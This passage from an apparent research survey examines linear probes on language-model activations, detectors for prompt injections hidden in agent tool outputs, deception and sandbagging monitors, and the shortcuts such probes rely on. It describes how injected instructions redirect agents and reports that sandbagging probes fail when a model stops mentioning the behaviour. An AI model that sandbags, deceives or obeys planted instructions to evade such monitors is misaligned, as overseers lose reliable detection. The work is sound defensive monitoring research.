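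Format may be part of the problem here too, since the role-playing answers are free dialogue and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice. Even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99 within the sandbagging collection, which would be surprising if the task required a subtle grasp of deception. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers, though, so the smaller models' probes were tested on deceptive text that those models hadn't written. The failures are a reason for caution about probes trained on a single collection, but they don't show how well a probe would transfer between deceptive answers that a model writes itself.

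## Matched negatives and what they repair

A language model agent reads emails, files and web pages for its user, and much of that text comes from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in such text so that the agent follows it instead of the user's request.

Probes for planted instructions offer the most direct test of matched negatives, because Kale and Vishwanath trained the same classifier with and without them.

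### What the standard negatives leave unmatched

The standard probe comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel booking site, and recorded the model's activation each time the model was about to act. A moment is positive if the tool output the agent has just read contains an injection. The negatives are the other moments of the attacked conversations, before or after the injection arrives. Across eight models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 on conversations whose application, attack wording and system instructions were all new to it.

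These negatives differ from the positives in more than the injection. The point right after the user's request can never be positive, because the agent has not yet read any tool output. Injections come later in the conversation, at predictable points, and each one makes the tool output longer.

Kale and Vishwanath built a text-only baseline from these differences, using seven numbers. Four describe the position: the step, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs together. A logistic regression on these numbers had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that appeared in its training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the standard probes. With only the four position numbers, the regression's AUROC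 was 0.80 to 0.86.

Dong and colleagues argued that larger training sets reduce shortcuts. As their training set grew, the gap in AUROC between training and held-out conversations narrowed. But a cue that both sets share, such as position, wouldn't show up in that gap. They also found that a probe for the model GLM-5.2 reached 0.944 after training on a single combination of application, attack and instructions. This may be less impressive than it looks, since the seven-number baseline also works in new applications.

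Matched cases had already exposed a similar problem in an agent that reads web pages as screenshots. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that almost perfectly separated steps with an attacker's banner on the screen from clean steps. When they replaced the attacker's message with gibberish of the same length, position and font, the probe could not reliably rank the attack above the gibberish. The test included only 20 attacks, and the 95% confidence interval for AUROC ran from about 0.33 to 0.65, so the probe may still be moderately able to tell them apart.

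Li and colleagues found that four numbers about position and length perfectly separated injections in the text of a page from clean steps, while the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. But this baseline had an unusual advantage because one of its numbers was the difference in length from the clean version of the same step, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every injection. They used their matched banners only for testing, so their study doesn't show whether training on such cases would have produced a better probe.

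### Twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks

Kale and Vishwanath built their matched cases around one attack format, a block of text with start and end markers that addresses the agent and is signed with the user's name. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The table shows what the agent might find when it opens that file. Everything before the agent opens the file is normally the same in each row.

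| Case | Text in the file | Should the probe flag it? | Formatted block | Attacker's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | A block asking for a transfer to the attacker's account | yes | yes | yes |
| Clean twin | The ordinary bill | no | no | no |
| Harmless look-alike | The same block, saying that a planning review has moved to Friday | no | yes | no |
| Plain-text attack | The request for a transfer, without the block | yes | no | yes |
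| Harmless instruction | A request to bring a laptop to a workshop | no | no | no |

A *clean twin* is taken from a run of the same task without an attack, at the same point in the conversation as the attack, so the probe can't use position as a shortcut. A *harmless look-alike* removes formatting as a shortcut. It also removes much of the length difference, because it adds about as much text as the attack. The plain-text attack is an extra positive that makes the probe less likely to rely on the block to detect an attack.

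The twins are nearly identical to the attacked prompts apart from the injection. For four of the models, Kale and Vishwanath replayed clean runs with the injection inserted, and 85 to 89% of the resulting prompts matched the attacked prompt token for token. In the remaining pairs, the agent had presumably taken a different step before it reached the injection.

The new training set keeps the standard negatives and adds a twin, a look-alike and a plain-text version of each attack in this format. It also adds every other moment of the clean runs. It contains no harmless instructions, so they are a useful test of whether the repair extends beyond the training cases.

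### The same classifier on two training sets

The main comparison uses logistic regression with the same settings on both training sets. The figures are medians over six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, at the default threshold of 0.5. The test conversations come from applications that appeared in training, but nearly all involve new user tasks.

| Measure | Standard data | With matched examples |
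|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attacks against clean twins | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 81% | 33% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 97% | 96% |

The false alarms fell, while the probe still flagged nearly all the plain-text attacks. The share of twins flagged fell from 58% to 4% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 41% to 25% for gpt-oss-20b. The original evaluation could not have shown this improvement, because both versions of the probe scored about 1.00 on it.

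The older standard probe, fitted with Dong and colleagues' recipe, did worse than either version in the table. It flagged 98% of the look-alikes and, as mentioned earlier, 80% of the twins. Some of the repaired probe's improvement over this one came from the fitting method, so comparing only these two would overstate the effect of the new examples.

The look-alikes produced this change even though they made up only about 2 to 4% of all negatives. Each model's training set had 445 to 584 of them and more than 12,000 standard negatives. Logistic regression was much more sensitive to a rare kind of negative here than the difference of means was in the earlier worked example.

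Fewer false alarms save money because a slower, more expensive system, such as a second language model, checks whatever these probes flag. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the cost for traffic in which 1% of tool outputs contain an attack. At the default threshold, the classifier trained on the standard data would send about 211,000 of every million outputs to the second check, and the version trained with matched examples would send about 74,000.

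Many operators would choose a stricter threshold, such as one that flags 1% of normal outputs from the training applications. At that threshold, the probe trained with matched negatives caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the probe trained without them caught 91%. Matched negatives therefore did more to reduce false alarms than to catch successful attacks.

### Adding one kind of example at a time

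To find out which additions mattered, Kale and Vishwanath added each to the standard data separately. They kept the classifier fixed and always used the layer chosen for the full training set, so the first row differs slightly from the earlier figures.

| Training data | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | AUROC against twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% | 85% | 0.94 |
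| + clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% | 0.97 |
| + every moment of the clean runs | 26% | 91% | 54% | 0.99 |
| + twins | 22% | 89% | 50% | 0.99 |
| + look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 0.94 |
| + plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% | 0.94 |
| + twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% | 0.98 |
| + all of these | 17% | 11% | 33% | 0.98 |

Clean conversations helped mainly when they included the moments where attacks occur in the attacked runs. The second and fourth rows add equally many clean moments, but adding twins reduced false alarms on other twins by 35 percentage points, while adding clean moments from other positions reduced them by only 12. Adding every moment of the clean runs worked almost as well as adding the twins alone. A developer can therefore run the same tasks without attacks and use every moment, and doesn't need to identify which ones match.

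Using twins as negatives barely reduced false alarms on look-alikes. A twin contains neither the formatted block nor the attacker's request, so a probe can separate attacks from twins by detecting the block alone. Using look-alikes as negatives prevents this, and it cut false alarms on other look-alikes from 96% to 12%.

Look-alike negatives reduced the share of twins flagged only from 57% to 37%. AUROC against twins stayed at 0.94, so they probably lowered scores in general, including those of attacks, rather than improving the ranking. Both false-alarm rates fell below 20% only when the negatives included both twins and look-alikes.

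Adding plain-text attacks to the twins and look-alikes raised the share of plain-text attacks flagged from 92% to 96%, but it also raised false alarms on harmless instructions from 26% to 33%. This makes sense because plain-text attacks and harmless instructions are both ordinary sentences asking for something, so the probe has to distinguish them by whether the request is meant for the agent and departs from what the user wanted. Used alone, plain-text attacks slightly increased false alarms on twins, perhaps because the probe had to rely less on the block and compensated by relying more on position.

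### The cost in new applications

Kale and Vishwanath also trained the probes on two of the four applications and tested them on the other two. The probe trained with matched examples still raised few false alarms, flagging a median 6% of twins and 10% of look-alikes, compared with 39% and 81% for the same classifier trained on the standard data. But it missed more attacks. At the default threshold, it flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 89% for the classifier trained on the standard data and 95% for the older standard probe.

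The default threshold is largely responsible. The probe trained with matched examples was slightly better than the other two at ranking plain-text attacks above their twins, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.82 and 0.78, but it gave lower scores to nearly everything in a new application. For real attacks in the block format, AUROC against twins was almost the same for the two training sets, at 0.91 and 0.92.

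A new threshold doesn't solve the whole problem. When Kale and Vishwanath set it to flag 1% of the new application's own normal outputs, the probe trained with matched examples caught 74% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The same classifier trained on the standard data caught 82%, and the older standard probe caught 87%. They attribute this to the strict threshold, which already lies above the scores of most twins, so scoring twins too highly does a probe little harm.

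In the ablation, with a threshold taken from the training applications, the probe trained with only the clean runs added caught 97% of successful attacks in new applications, compared with 82% for the probe trained with all the additions. But at the default threshold, the probe with only clean runs added flagged 65% of look-alikes. The better training set therefore depends on how often harmless text in the new application resembles an attack. It may also depend on the model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of twins, the probe with all the additions caught 96% of attacks in new applications for Qwen3-8B and 31% for Qwen3.5-9B.

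Matched examples also helped a classifier that used no activations. Kale and Vishwanath trained it on the words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In familiar applications, the matched examples reduced its false alarms on look-alikes from 81% to 4%. It ranked attacks above their twins about as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.99. The probe was better at detecting plain-text attacks, and its threshold transferred better. With thresholds from the training applications, the probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications, while the word classifier caught 38%.

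### Harmless data for deployed monitors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google trained to monitor Gemini for requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless training examples included ordinary chat and coding requests, as well as legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, called hard negatives, such as how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Security experts selected and labelled the single-message hard negatives. The team also generated longer conversations about security that never turn malicious, to match attacks whose purpose emerges only over several messages.

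These examples share the topic and vocabulary of the attacks, but they are not exact pairs like the clean twins. The nonlinear probe that the team selected for further experiments gave false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of single-message hard negatives and 11.5% of the longer harmless conversations. All 16 classifiers in the comparison, including language models prompted to do the same task, had more false alarms on single-message hard negatives than on ordinary short prompts, so a shortcut in the probes' training data can't be the only cause.

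Kramár and colleagues accept some of these errors deliberately. When setting the threshold, they give a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the false-alarm rate on hard negatives. The data they use to choose the threshold contain no hard negatives. This is a sensible choice for a service with an enormous amount of ordinary traffic, though security professionals would receive a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

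The team concludes that a monitor needs both varied training data and a suitable architecture. They did not train a version without hard negatives, so the contribution of those examples is unknown. The importance of architecture is clearer, since a linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3%. Matched negatives would probably not have fixed the linear probe, because averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful request among a huge number of harmless tokens.

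Another option is to change the activations instead of the examples. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, follow the user's message with an instruction to classify it, and give the probe the activation at the end of that instruction. They tested this on three models, using harmful prompts from nine collections and leaving each collection out of training in turn. The harmless prompts in each test came from one shared pool. When the instruction named the classes "malicious" and "benign", AUROC rose by an average of 0.038 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.032 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.006 for Qwen3.5-9B.

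The names of the classes made little difference to this gain. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining what they meant, raised AUROC by 3.6 points for Llama and 2.7 for Gemma. The names mattered much more for Llama at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the meaningful instruction raised the share of harmful prompts caught by 19.6 percentage points and the A/B version lowered it by 8.4.

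Since the harmless pool did not include matched versions of the attacks, the experiment doesn't show whether the instruction makes a probe less reliant on shortcuts. Tsatsos found that probes which rarely flag ordinary instructions can still flag many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. A developer could combine their instruction with matched negatives, and the two changes could well help with different problems.

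More negatives of the same kind seem to help mainly when positives are very scarce. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiments, a large surplus of ordinary email gave no average gain once there were 50 to 150 spam messages. The same happened on a test of honesty in Llama-3.3-70B. Training with 340 honest answers raised AUROC over balanced training by 0.055 when there were 1 to 10 dishonest answers, but by only 0.007 when there were 50 to 150. These experiments varied the number of negatives but not the kind, so they don't conflict with the large effect of a few hundred look-alikes.

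### Shortcuts that the pairs leave in place

Matched pairs can remove only the shortcuts that their designer thought of. All the look-alikes in training used the same formatted block. Kale and Vishwanath also tested harmless notices behind two other openings that AgentDojo's attacks use, "TODO:" and an imitation system message. In familiar applications, the repaired probe flagged 49% of these notices, compared with 11% of look-alikes in the familiar block. The same classifier trained on the standard data flagged 92% of the notices. In the repaired probe's training data, the two openings appeared only in attacks, so they still helped it distinguish attacks from harmless text. An obvious next step would be to train on look-alikes in every format.

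AgentDojo also reuses the attacker's details. Attacks in the banking application that request a transfer can all name the same account, and the workspace and travel applications share one email address. The twins and look-alikes don't contain these details, so a probe could partly succeed by recognising them. On new applications, which share none of these details with the training data, AUROC against twins was 0.92 instead of 0.98. The reused details may explain some of that difference, though the applications differ in many other ways. Running the probe on harmless texts that mention the attacker's account would test directly whether it relies on such details.

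The edits that create matched examples can introduce their own shortcuts, as one result in the ablation suggests. After training with look-alikes but no twins, the probe flagged 37% of twins but only 12% of look-alikes. A look-alike is essentially a twin with a suspicious block added, so the block should have made false alarms more likely. Something about the look-alikes must have lowered the score, possibly the style of the harmless notices, since the training and test notices come from two halves of the same pool of 80 sentences. Style can't fully explain the repair, though, because notices from the same pool still caused many false alarms behind the other two openings. False alarms on harmless instructions, which come from a separate pool, also fell considerably.

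Text written by a language model carries a similar risk. Tyagi and Heimersheim used GPT-4o-mini to generate additional spam from one to ten real messages. Doubling the number of positives with generated messages raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real messages. Multiplying the number of positives by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the generated messages. Some of those messages were also nearly identical.

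If a model writes only one side of a matched set, a probe can separate the positives from the negatives by that model's style. This may also be a weakness of Devbunova's paired training for evaluation awareness. Style would be a less useful cue if the same model rewrote both sides. When the property allows it, researchers can avoid the problem by using a simple rule, such as adding "not" to both true and false statements. For prompt injections, a useful check would be to put harmless notices from an unrelated source in the same formatted block and see whether false alarms remain low.

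## What a probe's accuracy says about linear accessibility

A property is linearly accessible at a given layer and token if some weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts it on held-out texts better than suitable baselines do. This is a stronger claim than saying the activation contains the information in some form. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with encrypted messages. An intercepted message can reveal the sender's plans to someone with unlimited computing power, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code.

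### What a linear reader gains from an activation

Xu and colleagues define *usable information* as the improvement in prediction that a restricted class of predictors gets from seeing some data. They measure prediction by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the examples. For linear probes, with labels $Y$ and activations $h$, the definition becomes

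$$I_{\text{linear}}(h\to Y)=\inf_{q}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y)\right]-\inf_{w,b}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_{w,b}(Y\mid h)\right]$$

where inf stands for the lowest value that the loss can approach. The first term belongs to someone who sees no activations and can only give each label a fixed probability $q$. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, this loss is 1 bit. The second term is the loss of the best possible linear probe. If the predictor could be any function at all, the difference would be Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

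Both averages include the negatives, so the result depends on the choice of negatives. Suppose the activations record perfectly whether a text is intact but contain nothing about its relevance to the prompt. With equal numbers of good answers and negatives, the usable information is 1 bit if all the negatives are corrupted and 0 if they are all irrelevant. If half the negatives are of each kind, it is 0.31 bits, because a corrupted text is certainly a negative but an intact one is a positive with probability two thirds. The model and the positives are the same in all three cases. The proportion of positives also affects the result. If only 13% of the examples are positive, even a perfect probe gains at most 0.56 bits, although its AUROC is still 1.0.

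The full bit against corrupted negatives therefore measures how readable damage is, even if the labels are called "good" and "bad".

The definition also explains how a probe can do better at layer 15 than on the input. Computation can't add to the Shannon information that the text contains about the label, but it can make more of that information usable, as decrypting a message does. When a probe improves from one layer to the next, the model has usually put the information into a form from which a weighted sum can better predict the label.

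In practice, usable information is estimated from limited data with imperfect probes. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error that typically halves when the number of examples quadruples. Log loss also penalises overconfidence, which AUROC ignores. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions. The mean AUROC on textbook-style questions was 0.775, but the probes' probabilities were off by an average of 0.34 across all the writing styles tested. Errors that large can make log loss higher than it would be for a constant guess. The estimated usable information would then be negative, even though the probes' ranking is informative.

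*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that averaging a predictor's results over a subgroup doesn't give the usable information for that subgroup, because the predictor was fitted to a different distribution. A probe fitted with mixed negatives may therefore do badly on the irrelevant ones even though a linear probe fitted with only those negatives would do well.

### A label that neither cue reveals

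Sometimes the choice of examples can guarantee that a linear probe needs more than simple cues. Suppose that the sentiment of a phrase depends on its adjective and on whether "not" comes before it:

| Phrase | Positive adjective, $P$ | Negated, $N$ | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 1 | 0 | positive |
| not wonderful | 1 | 1 | negative |
| terrible | 0 | 0 | negative |
| not terrible | 0 | 1 | positive |

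The sentiment is positive when exactly one of $P$ and $N$ is 1, a relation called exclusive-or. A weighted sum of the two cues gives each phrase a score of $aP + nN + b$. The two positive phrases score $a+b$ and $n+b$, and the two negative ones score $a+n+b$ and $b$. Both pairs add up to $a+n+2b$, so both positives can't score above a threshold while both negatives score below it. If all four combinations are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights.

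A probe can reach 75% accuracy without combining the cues. With $a=n=1$ and $b=0$, a threshold of 0.5 classifies three of the four phrases correctly. Logistic regression on balanced examples doesn't find this solution, because its loss is lowest when both weights are zero.

A third feature that is 1 for "wonderful" and "not terrible" and 0 for the other two would make the task trivial. No weighted sum of $P$ and $N$ produces such a feature, so a linear probe that succeeds must be using something the model computed by combining them. The affirmed and negated city statements have the same structure, since their truth depends on whether the city is in the country and whether the sentence contains "not".

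Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, compared the two kinds of task on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, using probes on the average activation over all tokens. For the simpler task, he put positive and negative adjectives into fixed templates, with different adjectives in the training and test prompts. For the other, he used negation as in the table.

| Layer | Plain sentiment, accuracy | Sentiment with negation, accuracy |
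|---|---|---|
| 0 (input vectors) | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1–3 | about 1.0 | 0.59, 0.64, 0.56 |
| 4–7 | about 1.0 | 0.73, 0.88, 0.97, 0.98 |
| 8 | about 1.0 | 1.000 |

The probe for plain sentiment was already perfect on the input vectors, before the model had processed them. Testing on new adjectives didn't prevent this, because words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar input vectors. A researcher who looked only at layer 8 would have seen almost the same score for both tasks and missed the difference.

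The negation test had only 64 prompts, so the scores at layers 1 to 3 are hard to tell from chance, but the later rise is far too large to be noise. Leung cautions that the curve shows where the combination becomes readable to this probe, not which parts of the model compute it.

### Do models combine features that they don't need?

The probe's accuracy may not mean that Gemma 3 1B had worked out the sentiment of the negated phrases by layer 8. An online post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the others, then ran them through LLaMA-2-13B. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. The model has no obvious use for that combination. If models combine features this freely, a linear probe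 could succeed on the negated phrases even if the model had done nothing specific to sentiment.

The finding also matters for matched negatives. Let $A$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the property to be detected, and let $B$ be another feature, coded the same way, that is $-1$ in every training text. Suppose the model computes both $aA$ and $cAB$, with equal and uncorrelated noise. In training, $AB$ always equals $-A$, so a difference-of-means probe uses both. Its score is proportional to $(a^2+c^2)A$ on the training texts and $(a^2-c^2)A$ on texts where $B$ is $+1$. If the combination is as strong as the property itself, the probe falls to chance on the new texts. If it is half as strong, the gap between the classes' mean scores is 60% as large as in training.

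So holding a feature constant in both classes may not make a probe independent of it. The fix in this example is to include both values of $B$ equally often in each class, because $AB$ then averages zero in both.

In LLaMA-2-13B, the combinations seem weaker than the features they combine. When directions in the activations were ranked by how much variation they explained, "not" appeared in the first direction and "Alice:" in the third, while their combination became visible only from about the sixth on. Probes for truth trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on those beginning with "Bob:".

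Commenters on the post disagreed about the cause and extent of the effect. One suggested that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, which would be enough for a probe to detect the combination. When the author shuffled LLaMA-2-13B's weights, the probe no longer beat the 75% accuracy possible without a combined feature, so the effect depends on something the model learned in training. Another commenter tried a different model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes detected each feature with over 90% accuracy but their combination with at most 75%. This preliminary result suggests that "arbitrary" is too strong. Combinations with "not" may be a special case, since predicting text often depends on what a negation applies to.

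### Ruling out memorisation

A linear probe can fit meaningless labels perfectly if it has few enough examples. In $d$ dimensions it has $d$ weights and a constant to adjust, so it can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, as long as the points have no special alignment. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so a probe can separate any 4,097 such examples into any two groups. With twice as many examples, it can still fit half of all possible labellings. Perfect accuracy on the 800 statements in Mishra and colleagues' main training set would therefore not show by itself that the probe had found a real pattern, which is why they tested on 200 statements about other facts.

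Scores on held-out data are less reliable if researchers also use that data to choose the layer. Mishra and colleagues report the best layer on each test set, which slightly inflates the scores. They also tried other ways of choosing the layer, and the average drop in AUROC on new writing styles ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the method.

A different control measures how much a probe can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that label each word with its part of speech, using activations from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its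 accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than one on the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4).

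Later work questioned whether the control task isolates memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompting method's score of 74.48% on a control task would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. The control's assumption that activations have no information about the random labels is also false, because activations encode which word is present and the word determines the label.

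Many recent studies instead shuffle the labels separately for each example. These labels follow no rule that could carry over to new examples, so even a very flexible probe should score near chance on held-out data, as Mishra and colleagues' probes did (0.488). Such a score makes errors in the evaluation less likely but gives little evidence about memorisation. Scores on this control can also be noisy when the test set is small. Leung's highest selectivity for plain sentiment was 0.73, which implies that the shuffled probe was right only about 27% of the time on a balanced test.

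Neither version detects a shortcut. If every harmful prompt ends in a full stop and no harmless one does, a probe that detects the full stop does well with the real labels and badly with random ones, so its selectivity is high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it interprets high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the target property.

Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the control to test for a shortcut based on position. Activations from early in a chain of reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so their probes could do well by detecting position. They shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label but removes any other information about the label. In the layers they focus on, all 50 probes did better with the real labels than with the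 shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Like matched negatives, shuffling within groups controls for a shortcut, but it changes the labels rather than the texts, so it needs no new examples.

### How much is already in the text

Text-only baselines test for shortcuts directly. Earlier examples are the comparison with reference answers on HaluEval and the seven position and length numbers for planted instructions. Conditional usable information makes this kind of comparison more exact. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes it as the information that predictors can use beyond what another variable already provides. If $W$ stands for the features in the text-only baseline, the activation's conditional usable information is the loss of the best predictor given $W$ minus the loss of the best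 predictor given both $W$ and the activation.

Subtracting the baseline's AUROC from the probe's can understate how much the activations add. If both score 0.80 and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference is zero, but a classifier that combined their scores would reach 0.88. A better test is to train a classifier on the baseline features and the activations together and measure how much it improves on the baseline.

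A probe also can't outperform every possible text classifier, because the model computes its activations from the text. On XSTest, for example, Tsatsos's text classifiers had AUROCs of 0.679 using single words, 0.680 using word pairs and 0.508 using prompt length. His probes did better in every group of prompts, but a stronger text classifier might close part of the gap.

The input layer provides another baseline that takes almost no extra compute. A probe trained on averaged input vectors detects cues that depend only on which words occur, as in Leung's first task and Goel and colleagues' planted errors. For probes that read the last token, the average is also a better check than that token's own input vector, which may be the same in every text even when the words reveal the label.

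Sometimes the text states the behaviour that a probe is meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at ICML 2026, tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In some examples, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning revealed the behaviour. Filtering out the tokens that revealed it lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. An earlier version of the study gives different figures.

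The researchers also trained models to show two of these behaviours, bias and sandbagging, without mentioning them. AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. The sandbagging probes apparently depended almost entirely on text that described sandbagging. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because developers most want monitors when the text gives no warning. The result is weaker evidence that the activations contain no information about hidden sandbagging, because the extra training changed the models as well as the text. A new probe trained on these models would test this better.

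In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) describe a related problem with probing models that reason before deciding whether to join a conversation. A probe at the end of the reasoning may only detect a decision the model has already written down. Only about 13% of the moments in their dataset call for the model to speak, so a probe that always predicted silence would be about 87% accurate.

Removing words can also create new differences. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC for probes of malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed, and concludes that the probes relied on surface cues. The probes clearly responded to those words, but an AUROC below 0.10 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance, and means that they almost always scored harmless prompts higher than malicious ones. Perhaps the harmless prompts kept some mildly suspicious words while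 the malicious ones lost theirs.

### Reading a failure

A probe's failure to separate hard negatives from positives is evidence about linear accessibility only if the probe was trained on hard negatives of that kind. Otherwise, the failure shows only that the probe's direction doesn't separate them. Another direction might, as Poulis and colleagues found when they retrained on longer lists of cities.

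Even then, the model may compute the property at another layer or token. Leung's negation probe scored 0.56 at layer 3 and 1.000 at layer 8, so a researcher who probed only layer 3 could have concluded that the model didn't combine the cues.

The probe may also have had too little data. Suppose the class means are 2 units apart in 4,096 dimensions and every entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.92. A difference-of-means probe fitted to $n$ examples of each class points in a direction whose cosine with the best one is about

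$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{4+2\cdot 4096/n}}$$

With 100 examples of each class, the AUROC is only about 0.62. With 10,000 of each, it is about 0.90. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so having few examples usually lowers the AUROC less, but a probe still needs more examples to detect subtle differences than obvious ones.

Researchers can train a small neural network on the same activations to test whether a property is present in non-linear form. When Mishra and colleagues did this for their medical probes, the network raised AUROC by an average of 0.037, and its confidence interval overlapped with the linear probe's in 15 of 16 comparisons. They conclude that the signal is mostly linear. That is plausible, but 800 training statements are few for a neural network with thousands of inputs, and overlapping intervals don't show that two probes are equally good. The gain is also slightly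 larger than the 0.031 drop they measured between medical specialties.

Even if the neural network had succeeded where the linear probe failed, the model might not have computed the property. Averaged input vectors contain the adjective and the word "not", so a neural network could compute the exclusive-or from them. A non-linear probe shows what a small network can compute from the activations, and the model may not have computed it.

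Mishra and colleagues' probes did much worse on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, where their AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 of the questions in the style of the training set made almost no difference (0.559 compared with 0.561), and differences in topic and writing style were too small to explain the drop. Mishra and colleagues suggest, by elimination, that the most likely cause is how the wrong answers were written, which would make this a case of harder negatives. The models may also know fewer of the correct answers. Comparing the probes only on questions that the models answer correctly would help separate these explanations.

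A *positive control* shows that a probe responds when the property is clearly present, which makes a low reading easier to interpret. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked Gemma 4 12B to rate the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague for fraud. The model attributed less malice to him than people do. To find out whether the model represented malice that its ratings didn't reflect, they trained linear probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differ only in the sentence about the person's motive. They scaled the probes so that texts stating the motive score 1 and texts stating its opposite score 0.

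When the doctor reported internally or to the authorities, the probe for intent to harm read 0.10 and 0.16. When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that he wanted to harm his colleague, the readings rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. Adding only a reason for resentment raised them by 0.24, and the model's ratings rose by a similar amount. The low original readings therefore probably don't mean that the probe can't detect malice in this story.

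The control was less convincing for self-interest. When the two doctors in the story were rivals for a job, the model's rating for self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.32. This probe may detect self-interest mainly when it is explicit in the text, so its low readings are weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent the motive.

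### From readable to used

The combination of "Alice:" and "not" also shows why a property can be readable without affecting what the model does. A probe can be trained to have any weights, but the weights of later layers are fixed. If a property lies along a direction $v$ and the next layer takes weighted sums of the activation with weights $u_1, u_2, \dots$, moving the activation by $\alpha v$ changes those sums by $\alpha(u_i\cdot v)$. If $v$ is perpendicular to every $u_i$, that layer can't respond to the change, but a probe with its weights along $v$ can still read the property perfectly.

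Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations and observing the output tests whether the model can respond to it. Wu and Shi did this with their motive directions. Moving the activations along a malevolent direction raised the ratings for both self-interest and intent to harm to human levels, so the model's ratings respond to that direction. The increase in both ratings also suggests that the direction isn't specific to a single motive. The rating for duty moved only after a push so large that the other ratings had gone past human levels. Very large changes can push activations outside their normal range, so it is useful to compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length.

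Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model needs it. With $\hat v$ as the direction scaled to length 1, researchers replace each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v$$

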